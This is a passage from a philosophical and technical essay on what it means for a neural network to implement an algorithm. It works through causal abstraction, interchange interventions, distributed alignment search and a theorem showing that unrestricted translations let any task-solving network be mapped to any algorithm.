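The network outputs yes when Y is 0 and no when Y is above 0. H1 + H2 is the distance between the first two digits, and H3 + H4 is the distance between the last two. K1 + K2 is the difference between those distances.

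We map the network to M by matching each digit with its input and letting Y stand for C, where Y = 0 means C = 1. H1 and H2 together stand for B1, which is 1 when they are equal, and H3 and H4 stand for B2 in the same way. The mapping leaves out the four K units.

| Run | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | K1, K2, K3, K4 | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
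| 1101, with H1 and H2 taken from 0110 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an interchange intervention, which fixes an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input. In M, B1 is 0 on the input 0110. Putting that value into the run on 1101 makes B1 and B2 both 0 and changes C from 0 to 1. Copying the values of H1 and H2 from the network's run on 0110 into its run on 1101 changes its output in the same way. On actual inputs, each pair of H units can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so nine combinations cover every interchange intervention on B1 and B2. The network matches M on all nine, which makes M a constructive abstraction of the network.

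The minus signs in the last rule are essential. With +0.99 instead of −0.99, Y would be 1.98 on 0110, and the network would wrongly answer no whenever both pairs differ. With exactly −1, the sum could never be positive, and the network would always answer yes.

For binary digits, K1 + K2 would be enough without K3 and K4. The extra units matter when other numbers stand for the objects, as in a larger version of the network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe. If the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, K1 + K2 is 2, which alone would count as no. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the sum below zero and gives the right answer. This works unless one distance is more than 199 times the other.

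The mapping covers only values that some input produces. If a technician forced H1 and H2 to 0.5 each, they would be equal, so the rule for B1 would count the first pair as matching. But they add up to 1, so the rest of the network would treat the pair as different. Geiger and colleagues avoid this conflict by limiting constructive abstraction to values that occur on actual inputs. This restriction is reasonable for explaining normal operation, but it leaves the mapping undefined for a network forced into an abnormal state.

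Constructive abstraction still admits the lookup table with latches, because every interchange intervention on the latches has the effect that M predicts. Excluding the table by requiring equal information would be awkward, because the hand-wired network also retains more information than it needs. After the digits 10, H1 is 1 and H2 is 0, and after 01 these values are swapped. H1 and H2 therefore show which digit was the 1, while B1 records only that the digits differ.

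### Describing the same system with other variables

Trained networks tend to spread each value across many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues allow a translation before the grouping. A translation is an invertible re-description of the system's variables. For example, a walker's position can be given as distances east and north, or as distances along two diagonal roads. Either pair of numbers determines the other, so neither description loses information.

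To get the rules for the new variables, we convert their values into old ones, apply the system's own rules and convert the results back. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that this always gives an exact transformation. To set one new variable, we compute the old variables' values with the old rules, convert them into new values, overwrite the one we want and convert everything back. This usually changes the rules for several of the old variables at once.

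These changes still behave like settings of separate variables. Two changes to different variables have the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable replaces the first. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of the digits of a whole number. Setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 2 gives 392 in either order, even though a single variable holds the whole number. Flipping a binary digit doesn't behave this way, because a second flip restores the original value.

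According to Geiger and colleagues, implementation is abstraction-under-translation. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation from an allowed class. The definition doesn't specify the class, which could contain only rotations, for example, or every invertible function.

### A rival circuit

Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit, M*, to show how much a translation can change. It has the same inputs and output as M but different internal variables:

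- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
- C = D2

D2 already holds the final answer, and D1 affects nothing. We could build M* by taking the sixteen-cell lookup table and adding one XNOR gate that reads the first two digits and has no connection to the output.

M* nevertheless translates into M. We keep D1 as B1 and replace D2 with XNOR(D1, D2), which becomes B2. In arithmetic modulo 2, where XNOR(x, y) = 1 + x + y, D2 is 1 + B1 + B2. So

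XNOR(D1, D2) = 1 + B1 + (1 + B1 + B2) = B2,

because 1 + 1 and B1 + B1 are both 0. The step is reversible, since XNOR(B1, B2) gives D2 back. On 1101, for example, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, which translates to B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, as in M. The idle gate is necessary because B1 and B2 together have four possible values. D2 alone has only two, so no invertible re-description could turn it into both.

The translation also determines how to carry out M's interventions on M*. Suppose we want to set B1 to 1. In M, this leaves B2 equal to XNOR(A3, A4). In M*, D1 must therefore be 1, and D2 must be XNOR(1, B2), which is just B2, so its new rule is XNOR(A3, A4). If we set B1 to 0 instead, D1 must be 0 and D2 must be XNOR(0, B2). This is the opposite of B2, so the new rule is XOR(A3, A4). The same reasoning gives the interventions on B2:

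| Intervention on M | D1 in M* | D2 in M* |
|---|---|---|
| B1 = 1 | 1 | XNOR(A3, A4) |
| B1 = 0 | 0 | XOR(A3, A4) |
| B2 = 1 | unchanged | XNOR(A1, A2) |
| B2 = 0 | unchanged | XOR(A1, A2) |

With the input 1101 and B1 set to 0, D2 becomes XOR(0, 1) = 1, so C is 1, and M gives the same answer. These entries assume no earlier intervention. If someone has already set B2 to 1, setting B1 to 1 fixes D2 at 1 regardless of A3 and A4.

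Whether M* implements M depends on the translations we allow. If we allow this one, we can use M* to answer every "what if" question about M correctly, and we can change B1 without disturbing B2. Geiger and colleagues are therefore inclined to accept M* as an implementation of M. They say the feeling that M* doesn't really carry out M comes from a separate concern about what makes a good explanation.

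The case against M* is that the table's designer may never have built anything that compares the last two digits. To set B1 to 1 in M*, a technician has to replace D2's rule with a comparison of A3 and A4. On a chip with M's wiring, the technician only has to force one wire, because the chip already makes that comparison. Forcing D1 alone in M* has no effect on the output. Chalmers's conditions also exclude M*, because neither D1 nor D2 carries the value of B2 by itself. Excluding M* seems the better verdict if "implements" is supposed to distinguish a device that compares both pairs from one that looks up the answer.

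### Searching for a rotation

Rotations are a much tamer kind of translation. A simple case comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A tiny network computes AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

- first unit = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
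- second unit = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

The network adds the two units, subtracts 1.8 and outputs 1 if the result is positive. We can test whether the first unit carries the first input by running the network on 0, 1 and replacing that unit's value with its value from a run on 1, 1. If the unit carries the first input, the output should change to 1.

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Result | Answer |
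|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0, 1, with the first unit from 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 0, 1, with the first rotated coordinate from 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1 |

Copying the unit fails because each unit mixes both inputs. But if we rotate the pair of values back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x1. Copying that coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives the right answer.

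In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Train a network on the task, then freeze it so that its connections no longer change.
2. Choose an algorithm to test, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
3. Run the network on a base input and on one or more source inputs, and record the layer's activations each time.
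4. Rotate the activations, replace the base run's coordinates for a variable with those from a source run, rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Make the same interchange intervention on the algorithm and compare the two outputs.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with new inputs.

For two variables, the fourth step replaces the base activations b with

R⁻¹(P0·R·b + P1·R·s1 + P2·R·s2),

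where R is the rotation and s1 and s2 are the activations from two source runs. P1 and P2 keep only the coordinates assigned to the first and second variable. P0 keeps the rest, which come from the base run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which any invertible function that a computer can learn may take the place of the rotation.

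The score is the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and source inputs are always the same, this is the network's ordinary accuracy. A score of 50% may not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. In M*, for example, the accuracy is 50% if we skip the translation and treat D1 as B1, because copying D1 from another input never changes the answer, while copying B1 in M changes it for half of all pairs of inputs. With the translation, the accuracy is 100%.

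Méloux and colleagues call this approach "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. A high score therefore supports the proposed algorithm but doesn't rule out alternatives that nobody has proposed.

### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with three layers that had learned the same-or-different task. A list of four random numbers stood for each object, and the networks judged objects they had never met with perfect accuracy. The researchers tested M and two simpler algorithms. One compares only the first pair and leaves the rest to the final step, and the other merely stores the first object. These are the accuracies for a network with 16 neurons in each layer and eight coordinates for each variable, together with two attempts to match M to groups of neurons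 without a learned rotation:

| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First comparison only, learned rotation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object only, learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| M, best group of neurons found by search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| M, neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

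So these networks matched M, but only after a rotation of the first hidden layer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues published this result in 2023. It bore on an old dispute about whether neural networks could solve such tasks the way symbolic programs do. Some psychologists had argued that neural networks couldn't even generalize properly.

Flexible fitting is unlikely to explain the perfect score, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 independent angles and the researchers fitted it to 640,000 examples. The evidence that no grouping of neurons would work is weaker, because the search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the experiment with a search that added neurons one at a time, choosing whichever helped most. Groups of neurons again generally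 did worst.

Low scores for learned rotations also need careful interpretation. Any rotation that works for both comparisons also works for the first comparison alone, so the second row should have reached about 1.00 in the first layer. It reached only 0.90, so the search missed a better rotation. Sutter and colleagues found the same decline in later layers with rotations, but more flexible translations gave close to perfect accuracy for M in every layer. We therefore can't conclude from the table that the later layers have lost the two comparisons.

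As a check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied the method to untrained networks with random connections, which answer at chance. No rotation raised the accuracy in small networks. The accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer gives the search more structure to use. So even with rotations, a high score in a very wide layer is weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

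A further test addresses the problem of the latches, each of which holds one of the digits by itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the coordinates assigned to B1 in the trained network, to see whether some of those coordinates carried the first object by itself. The accuracy was only 0.51, whereas copying the first latch in the table with latches would have worked every time.

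A language model gave the opposite result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 Google model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and adding a "not" reverses the direction of the implication. The natural algorithm checks how the two words are related and whether there is a negation. A rotation in BERT's ninth layer matched this algorithm perfectly. But the coordinates for the relation between the words split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Much like the latches, the layer held the two words, and the comparison happened later.

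This second test gives good reason to think that the first network compares the objects in a way the lookup table doesn't. It doesn't show that the layer has discarded the objects. Sutter and colleagues report signs that the first object is still present in the hidden activations, although they couldn't manipulate it reliably with any of their translations.

### Compared with Chalmers's conditions

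Causal abstraction keeps Chalmers's strong conditionals and makes them easier to test by turning each one into a prediction about an intervention. It also drops the rule about regions, which had excluded networks that spread B1 and B2 over the same neurons. Interchange-intervention accuracy can measure partial fit, such as an algorithm that fits a network 90% of the time, whereas Chalmers's definition gives only a yes or a no.

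The account also handles software that runs on other software. If one exact transformation leads from the hardware to an emulator and another leads from the emulator to a game, together they form an exact transformation from the hardware to the game. The account covers virtual memory as well. Suppose a pointer records which of two memory cells holds B1, and the other cell holds B2. The mapping from the pointer and the two cells to the pointer, B1 and B2 is a translation, because we can work out either set of values from the other.

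The definition relates one causal model to another, so researchers must first describe the physical system as a causal model. This is easy for an artificial network, because they know every connection and can change any activation exactly. For a rock or a brain, they have to choose the variables, which again raises Scheutz's question about which physical theory to start from.

Researchers also have no consensus on which of several related definitions of abstraction suits which situation, as Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They propose a stricter form of constructive abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's rules must correspond to a particular arrangement of the system's mechanisms. They leave open how often typical examples meet this condition.

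A network may also pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives the example of three concepts that lie along three directions in a plane. No rotation can give each concept its own coordinate, because a plane has only two. The paper offers a more general definition of abstraction for such cases.

### Which translations to allow

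Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, would admit the trained networks and exclude M*. To see why M* is excluded, suppose D1 and D2 are real numbers and C is 1 when D2 is above some threshold t. Under a linear translation, an interchange intervention on B1 makes D2 the sum of a number from the source run, f0 or f1 depending on the source's value of B1, and a number from the base run, g0 or g1 depending on the base's value of B2. To match M, f0 + g0 and f1 + g1 must be above t, while f0 + g1 and f1 + g0 must not be. This is impossible because the first two sums and the last two have the same total.

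But requiring the translation to be linear doesn't exclude the table with latches, which needs no translation. This requirement also seems too strict for ordinary computers. The translation for virtual memory isn't linear, because the pointer determines which cell to read, yet a computer keeps running a program when the operating system moves its data.

Allowing every invertible function would admit virtual memory, but it would also bring back M* and the rotating switch, because the step from the switch's four positions to the values of B1 and B2 is a translation. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on translations and under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task.

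## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

The theorem concerns networks that calculate in layers and algorithms that run from input to output without loops or randomness. It uses the version of abstraction-under-translation that researchers test in practice, in which every value that an intervention puts into a run comes from another run. Sutter and colleagues prove that any such algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of any such network under five assumptions:

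- The inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
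- The network has enough room. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinate, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
- The network solves the task, so its answers already agree with the algorithm's.

Texts and digital images are countable. Inputs made of real numbers, like those in the same-or-different experiments, are not.

The assumption about information is the most restrictive. Units that use ReLU can erase differences between inputs. In the small network wired by hand for circuit M, for example, the pairs 00 and 11 both leave H1 and H2 at 0. No translation of that layer can recover the first digit, so the layer can't match an algorithm that stores it. Other networks seem to erase less. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely loses nothing about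 its input when its connections are random, if we treat its numbers as exact. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the same-or-different task for four binary digits, and one of its layers has three neurons. We want to show that this layer holds M's variables B1 and B2, however the network actually solves the task. The translation turns the three activations into three new coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and one extra.

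We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their digits as a binary number, so 1101 is 13 and 0110 is 6. The translation maps the network's activations on input 13 to the coordinates (13, 13, 13), and its activations on input 6 to (6, 6, 6). This is possible because no two inputs share the same activations. Each coordinate alone now identifies the whole input. To read off B1, we find the input that its coordinate identifies and work out whether the first two digits of that input match.

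Now we copy the B1 coordinate from the run on 0110 into the run on 1101. No input produces the result, (6, 13, 13), so we can choose which activations it stands for. M predicts yes because B1 and B2 are both 0. We therefore choose activations that no input produces in this layer and that make the rest of the network output yes.

| Coordinates | B1, B2 | M's answer | Activations they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
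| 13, 13, 13 | 1, 0 | no | those on input 1101 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0 | yes | those on input 0110 |
| 6, 13, 13 | 0, 0 | yes | unused ones that lead to yes |
| 13, 6, 6 | 1, 0 | no | unused ones that lead to no |

There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of coordinates, and ordinary runs produce only 16 of them. Each of the other 4,080 needs its own unused activations. There are always enough, because if one setting of the activations leads to yes without a tie, so does every setting close enough to it, and even a tiny region of such settings contains uncountably many. The last step extends the translation to all remaining activations so that it is invertible everywhere.

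When an algorithm's variables lie in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and the spare coordinates carry the record of earlier values forward. The construction does not depend on M. We would only have to choose the unused activations differently for another algorithm with the same answers.

### Compared with Putnam's rock and Chalmers's memory

Putnam also sorted physical states after working out what the automaton does, but his mapping covered only one run of a rock, while the mapping in this proof covers every input and every interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument because it also applies to algorithms with many separate variables.

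The construction is closer to Chalmers's own counterexample, the system in which every part records the previous states of all the parts. Here too, every coordinate contains the complete input, and the mapping does the calculation. Chalmers could reply that his system would soon become larger than the universe. The theorem avoids this problem by using real numbers, since a single real number has enough digits to hold a record of any length. An actual computer stores each activation with a limited number of digits, so the proof describes an idealized network, though the limit hardly matters for short computations such as this one.

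Requiring causal relevance would not help either, because changing the translated coordinates, unlike changing the idle tape, changes the activations and therefore the answer. Requiring each coordinate to carry the same information as its variable works better, because B1 should carry only whether two digits match, while its coordinate in the proof carries all four digits.

### Fitting translations to networks

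A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to fit non-linear translations, as well as testing groups of neurons and linear translations. Each non-linear translation was a reversible network, which splits the activations into two halves and adds a function of one half to the other. Each step is invertible, however complicated the function is, because the first half stays unchanged and can be used to recompute the function and subtract it. The translation from the rival circuit M* to M has this form, since it keeps D1 and adds a function of D1 to D2. Adding layers to the reversible network, or making them wider, makes the translation more powerful.

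These translations matched M in every layer of networks trained on the same-or-different task. In the first layer of untrained networks with random connections, the most powerful translation still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% in the best of five attempts, on interventions that were not used to fit it. As the networks learned the task, simpler translations gradually became as accurate.

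A more telling test uses networks whose algorithm the researchers chose. The task has three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R be 1 when the first, second and third pair match. The answer is yes if P and Q are both 1 or if Q and R are both 1. One algorithm calculates "P and Q" and "Q and R" and then checks whether either is 1. Another calculates Q and "P or R" and then checks whether both are 1. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to hold the values of one algorithm in particular neurons of the second layer, and then tested that layer for both:

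| Algorithm the network learned | Its own score, linear | Rival's score, linear | Rival's score, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| Q, "P or R" | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

Linear translations identified the right algorithm, but non-linear ones did not distinguish it from its rival. The values that the network learned to hold can't explain the rival's success in the top row, because when "P and Q" and "Q and R" are both 0, Q may be either 0 or 1. The translation must have used other information about the objects that was still in the layer, as in the proof.

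The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia suite on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is Juana, since Kristi is the giver. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names, including the answer, come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Copying this variable's value from a sentence with the other order should therefore switch the answer.

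The models had 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters (adjustable connections), and only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear translations of the middle layer matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of all four sizes. After training, the match was worse for the two smaller models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these two models' activations bunch together in a few directions, which makes the information harder to reach.

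The fitting was not always easy. In an untrained model with 31 million parameters, the error stayed flat for thousands of steps before it suddenly fell. The researchers found no fitting translation for one of five differently seeded versions of the largest model, even though that version had learned the task. They may not have tuned the search enough. The perfect fit to untrained models also disappeared when the test sentences used new names.

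### What a perfect score on an untrained network means

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task. Untrained networks don't, so these experiments go beyond the theorem. They also show that a network can get a perfect score without meeting the definition. An interchange intervention that copies a value from a run into the same run changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary answer. If that answer is wrong, the network fails to match the algorithm. An untrained Pythia model therefore can't implement the algorithm under any translation, but it can still score 100% if the test pairs different sentences and leaves out ordinary runs.

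The score can then reflect what the translation itself can do. An untrained model's activations still contain the sentence, and the translation can learn to read the order of the names from them and write in activations that lead to the right name. Researchers can partly fix this by also counting ordinary runs, but the problem would remain for networks that do solve the task, where the theorem applies in full.

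Geiger and colleagues describe the same experiments differently. They report that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify suitable interventions, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This seems to contradict the near-perfect scores, but it fits the results for one algorithm well. On the same-or-different task, the score for the algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of translation.

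Follow-up tests suggest why. On the examples used to fit it, the translation reached over 99% when there were only 1,000 of them but at most 55% when there were 1,280,000, so it could memorize a short list but could not fit the general rule. The trained network also preserves information about the objects only in very small differences between activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance found between inputs with the same pattern of matches was about 0.0003, compared with about 0.015 for inputs with different patterns. Among the raw inputs, these distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The information survives, as the theorem requires, but a translation has to magnify these differences greatly to use it.

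So the remark by Geiger and colleagues is probably right about this algorithm, but too broad if it covers all the algorithms. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists for each algorithm, but not that a search can find one. The search is harder for some algorithms than for others, which suggests that its difficulty could be evidence about what a network does.

### Accuracy against complexity

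To use difficulty as evidence, researchers would have to decide how powerful a translation may be. Allowing only linear translations may miss values that a network encodes non-linearly, but if powerful non-linear ones are allowed, a high score is little evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and find no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

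The largest Pythia model, which begins to learn the task with the names after about 3,000 training steps, illustrates the choice. Translations using an eight-layer reversible network matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear translations rose roughly when the model's own performance did. This makes the linear result look more informative, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend making the choice case by case, based on what one has reason to believe about the code.

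Researchers already knew this problem from their work on probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. But a powerful probe can work out a property that the network never calculates, and a weak one can miss a property that the network encodes in a complicated way. Researchers turned to interventions partly to avoid this problem, because interventions test whether the network uses the information. Sutter and colleagues show that the choice of translation raises the same problem for interventions.

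They list several remedies from the earlier debate, none of which settled it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorize by checking how well it learns arbitrary labels. In 2020, a group including Tiago Pimentel, also an author of the theorem, suggested reporting accuracy at each level of probe complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov combined accuracy and complexity in one number, the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who has the activations.

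Similar checks are useful for translations, such as comparing a trained network's scores with those of an untrained one. By that standard, the linear scores on the Pythia models are some evidence of what training produced, but the non-linear scores are none. The comparison doesn't establish how large a gap is enough, and Millhouse's simplicity criterion also lacked a threshold.

### When simple translations also mislead

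Restricting the translations doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues had already shown that several algorithms can match the same small network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Sun and Toneva therefore treat a successful match as necessary but not sufficient for implementation.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) described a further problem, which they call an interpretability illusion. An intervention can have the predicted effect because it activates a different pathway from the one the network normally uses. A network with three units and one input x is enough to show how. In ordinary runs h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is 2 × h2 + h3. The network therefore copies its input through h3. The unit h1 has no effect, and h2 is never active. Now suppose a researcher translates h1 and h2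 into their sum and their difference, which is a rotation apart from scale, and copies only the sum from another run:

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with the sum h1 + h2 from x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes exactly as it would if the sum carried the input to the output. This works for every pair of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is perfect, even though the network normally carries the input to the output through h3. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, replied to Makelov in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on how we define a cause. They are partly right, because the sum does control the output, but an engineer repairing the network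 would need to know about h3.

The problem appears when we test h3, the unit that the mapping leaves out. If we force h3 to 7 while x is 1, the output becomes 7, although in the algorithm only the sum matters. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares over thirty ways of scoring an explanation, using ten systems with agreed explanations and versions in which the explanation is deliberately wrong. Only scores based on interventions reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones, and only when they also covered the unmapped variables. According to the paper, interchange-intervention accuracy checks only outputs, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an abstraction is correct.

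But the benchmark uses a mapping specified by hand, so it doesn't settle which mappings to allow. Testing unmapped variables would not always detect the theorem's mappings either. In the four-digit example, copying the spare coordinate from another run never changes the answer, because we choose the unused activations based only on B1 and B2.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) instead starts from a mapping and examines how much the description of the system can change before the mapping breaks. The system's coordinates are divided into blocks, one for each of the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that every abstraction that maps these blocks to the variables survives if we re-describe each block separately, in any invertible way, and then move the coordinates around while keeping track of which block they belong to. Any re-description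 that goes beyond this breaks at least one abstraction.

Their example of a harmful change has two binary variables, X1 and X2. It replaces X1 with Y1 = XOR(X1, X2) and keeps X2 as Y2. Setting X1 to 0 then means setting Y1 to whatever value Y2 has, instead of to a constant. The translation from M* to M mixes variables in nearly the same way.

This result is useful when a learning method can recover the right blocks but not the coordinates inside them. Some methods provably do this under assumptions about how the data arose. Interventions on whole blocks then keep their meaning from one trained network to another. But the proof assumes the original blocks and their match with the algorithm, so it doesn't help a researcher who has only a network and its answers choose between M and a rival.

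Sun and Toneva avoid that choice by asking only whether two networks use the same algorithm, without naming it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. If two networks share an algorithm, each should resemble the other at least as closely as it resembles its own variants. On the task of checking lists of ten numbers, pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms averaged about 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network scored 0.01. On the task with the names, scores within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.92 and 0.73, though not necessarily in that order, and the score between the families was only 0.13. The method measures resemblance by linear maps, so it depends on the linear restriction and doesn't justify it.

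### A recipe for control

Geiger and colleagues also read the theorem more favourably, comparing it with results on internal models, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a similar result in 2024. According to these theorems, an agent that behaves successfully must have a corresponding internal structure. Those who prove such theorems usually present this as good news, because it narrows down what a successful agent can be like before anyone looks inside. But the theorems don't restrict the mapping between the structure and the agent's physical states, or specify how the agent represents anything.

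On this reading, the proof by Sutter and colleagues shows how to take a network and an algorithm for the task it solves, and construct interventions that control the network as if it were running that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accepted M* as an implementation of M because it allows this kind of control. They apply the same reasoning here, though they add that constructing the interventions may not be feasible in practice.

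The work this recipe requires is a reason not to treat the resulting control as knowledge of the network. To choose activations for (6, 13, 13), we first had to work out M's answer for that combination, and then find activations that make the network give it. We had to do the same for the other 4,079 combinations. We used the network's answers on ordinary inputs and its supply of unused states, but we had to supply everything that distinguishes M from its rivals. Similarly, if a regulator's supposed model appears only under a mapping that someone built by calculating what the model would do, that model can't be what makes the regulator successful.

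## Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour on unobserved inputs

A mapping made by following the theorem's proof lets us control a network on every input the mapping covers, but it may not help with unobserved inputs, which are inputs that were used neither to test the system nor to fit the mapping. Conversely, an algorithm can predict a system's answers on new inputs even if the system works differently.

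### Control without prediction

We return to the three-neuron layer from the proof, in a network that solves the same-or-different task for four binary digits. This time, we build the translation from fifteen of the sixteen inputs, all but 1101. The recipe works as before. Each combination of coordinates that none of the fifteen inputs produces needs unused activations that lead to M's answer. The activations that the network would have on 1101 now count as unused. If they lead to the answer no, we can use them for any combination on which M's answer is no, such as a B1 coordinate from 0100 with a B2 coordinate from 0011.

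Under this mapping, the network matches M on fifteen inputs and on every interchange intervention among them. But on the remaining input, 1101, the mapping gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, which means that the first pair differs and the second matches, when the reverse is true. The mapping also doesn't help us predict the network's answer on 1101, because we could have built an equally perfect mapping from the other fifteen inputs if the network had answered yes. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, which means fitting the known cases so closely that the fit is no guide to new ones.

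### Prediction without the right algorithm

The two-state machine that tracks whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s predicts every answer of a chip with M's wiring. The chip doesn't implement this algorithm, because it takes in all four digits at once and keeps no running count, but the algorithm is good enough for someone who only wants to know the chip's answers.

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that scientists can explain an ability without knowing how the system's parts produce it. They do this by naming a mathematical function that the system computes and showing how computing it in the system's normal surroundings amounts to exercising the ability. For example, in one theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. In another theory, desert ants get home by computing the distance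 and direction to the nest from wherever they are.

Egan disagrees with philosophers who think a model of the brain explains something only to the extent that it reveals a mechanism. David M. Kaplan, for instance, requires the model's variables to correspond to components or activities of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables to correspond to causal relations between the components.

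Egan replies by citing the brain circuit that turns eye velocity into eye position, which Schweizer had used as an example of an incomplete explanation. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the eyes' position. In Sebastian Seung's model, a brainstem network does this by adding up pulses that signal eye movements. The network has no special input or output units, and only the state of the whole network, not any unit or group of units, represents the eye's position. After each pulse, that state settles at a point on a line of stable states, and each point represents one eye position. Since a whole network is not one of its own components, the model does not meet Kaplan's requirement. Egan thinks accepting the requirement would deprive much promising neuroscience of its explanatory value.

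This is a good objection to requiring a separate part for each variable, but it doesn't count against causal abstraction. Distance along the line is a new variable that re-describes the state of the whole network, and a translation can introduce such variables. Egan still requires a mapping for inputs and outputs. On her view, a system adds if the physical states that stand for two numbers cause it to enter the state that stands for their sum. She also accepts that a computational model is incomplete until it specifies the algorithm and the neural hardware.

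Egan's best argument is that knowing which function a system computes lets us predict its outputs on inputs that nobody has tried. A pocket calculator and a human brain almost certainly add in different ways, but knowing that both compute addition lets us predict their answers to a huge range of new sums. These predictions assume that the function continues to hold outside the data, and any finite set of data fits many functions. They also fail at some point. A calculator with an eight-digit display can't show a nine-digit sum, and Egan recognizes this limit. Knowing the function lets us predict the calculator's correct answers, but we need to know more about its mechanism to predict whether it will show an error message or drop a digit when a sum is too long.

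### The argument for separating the two

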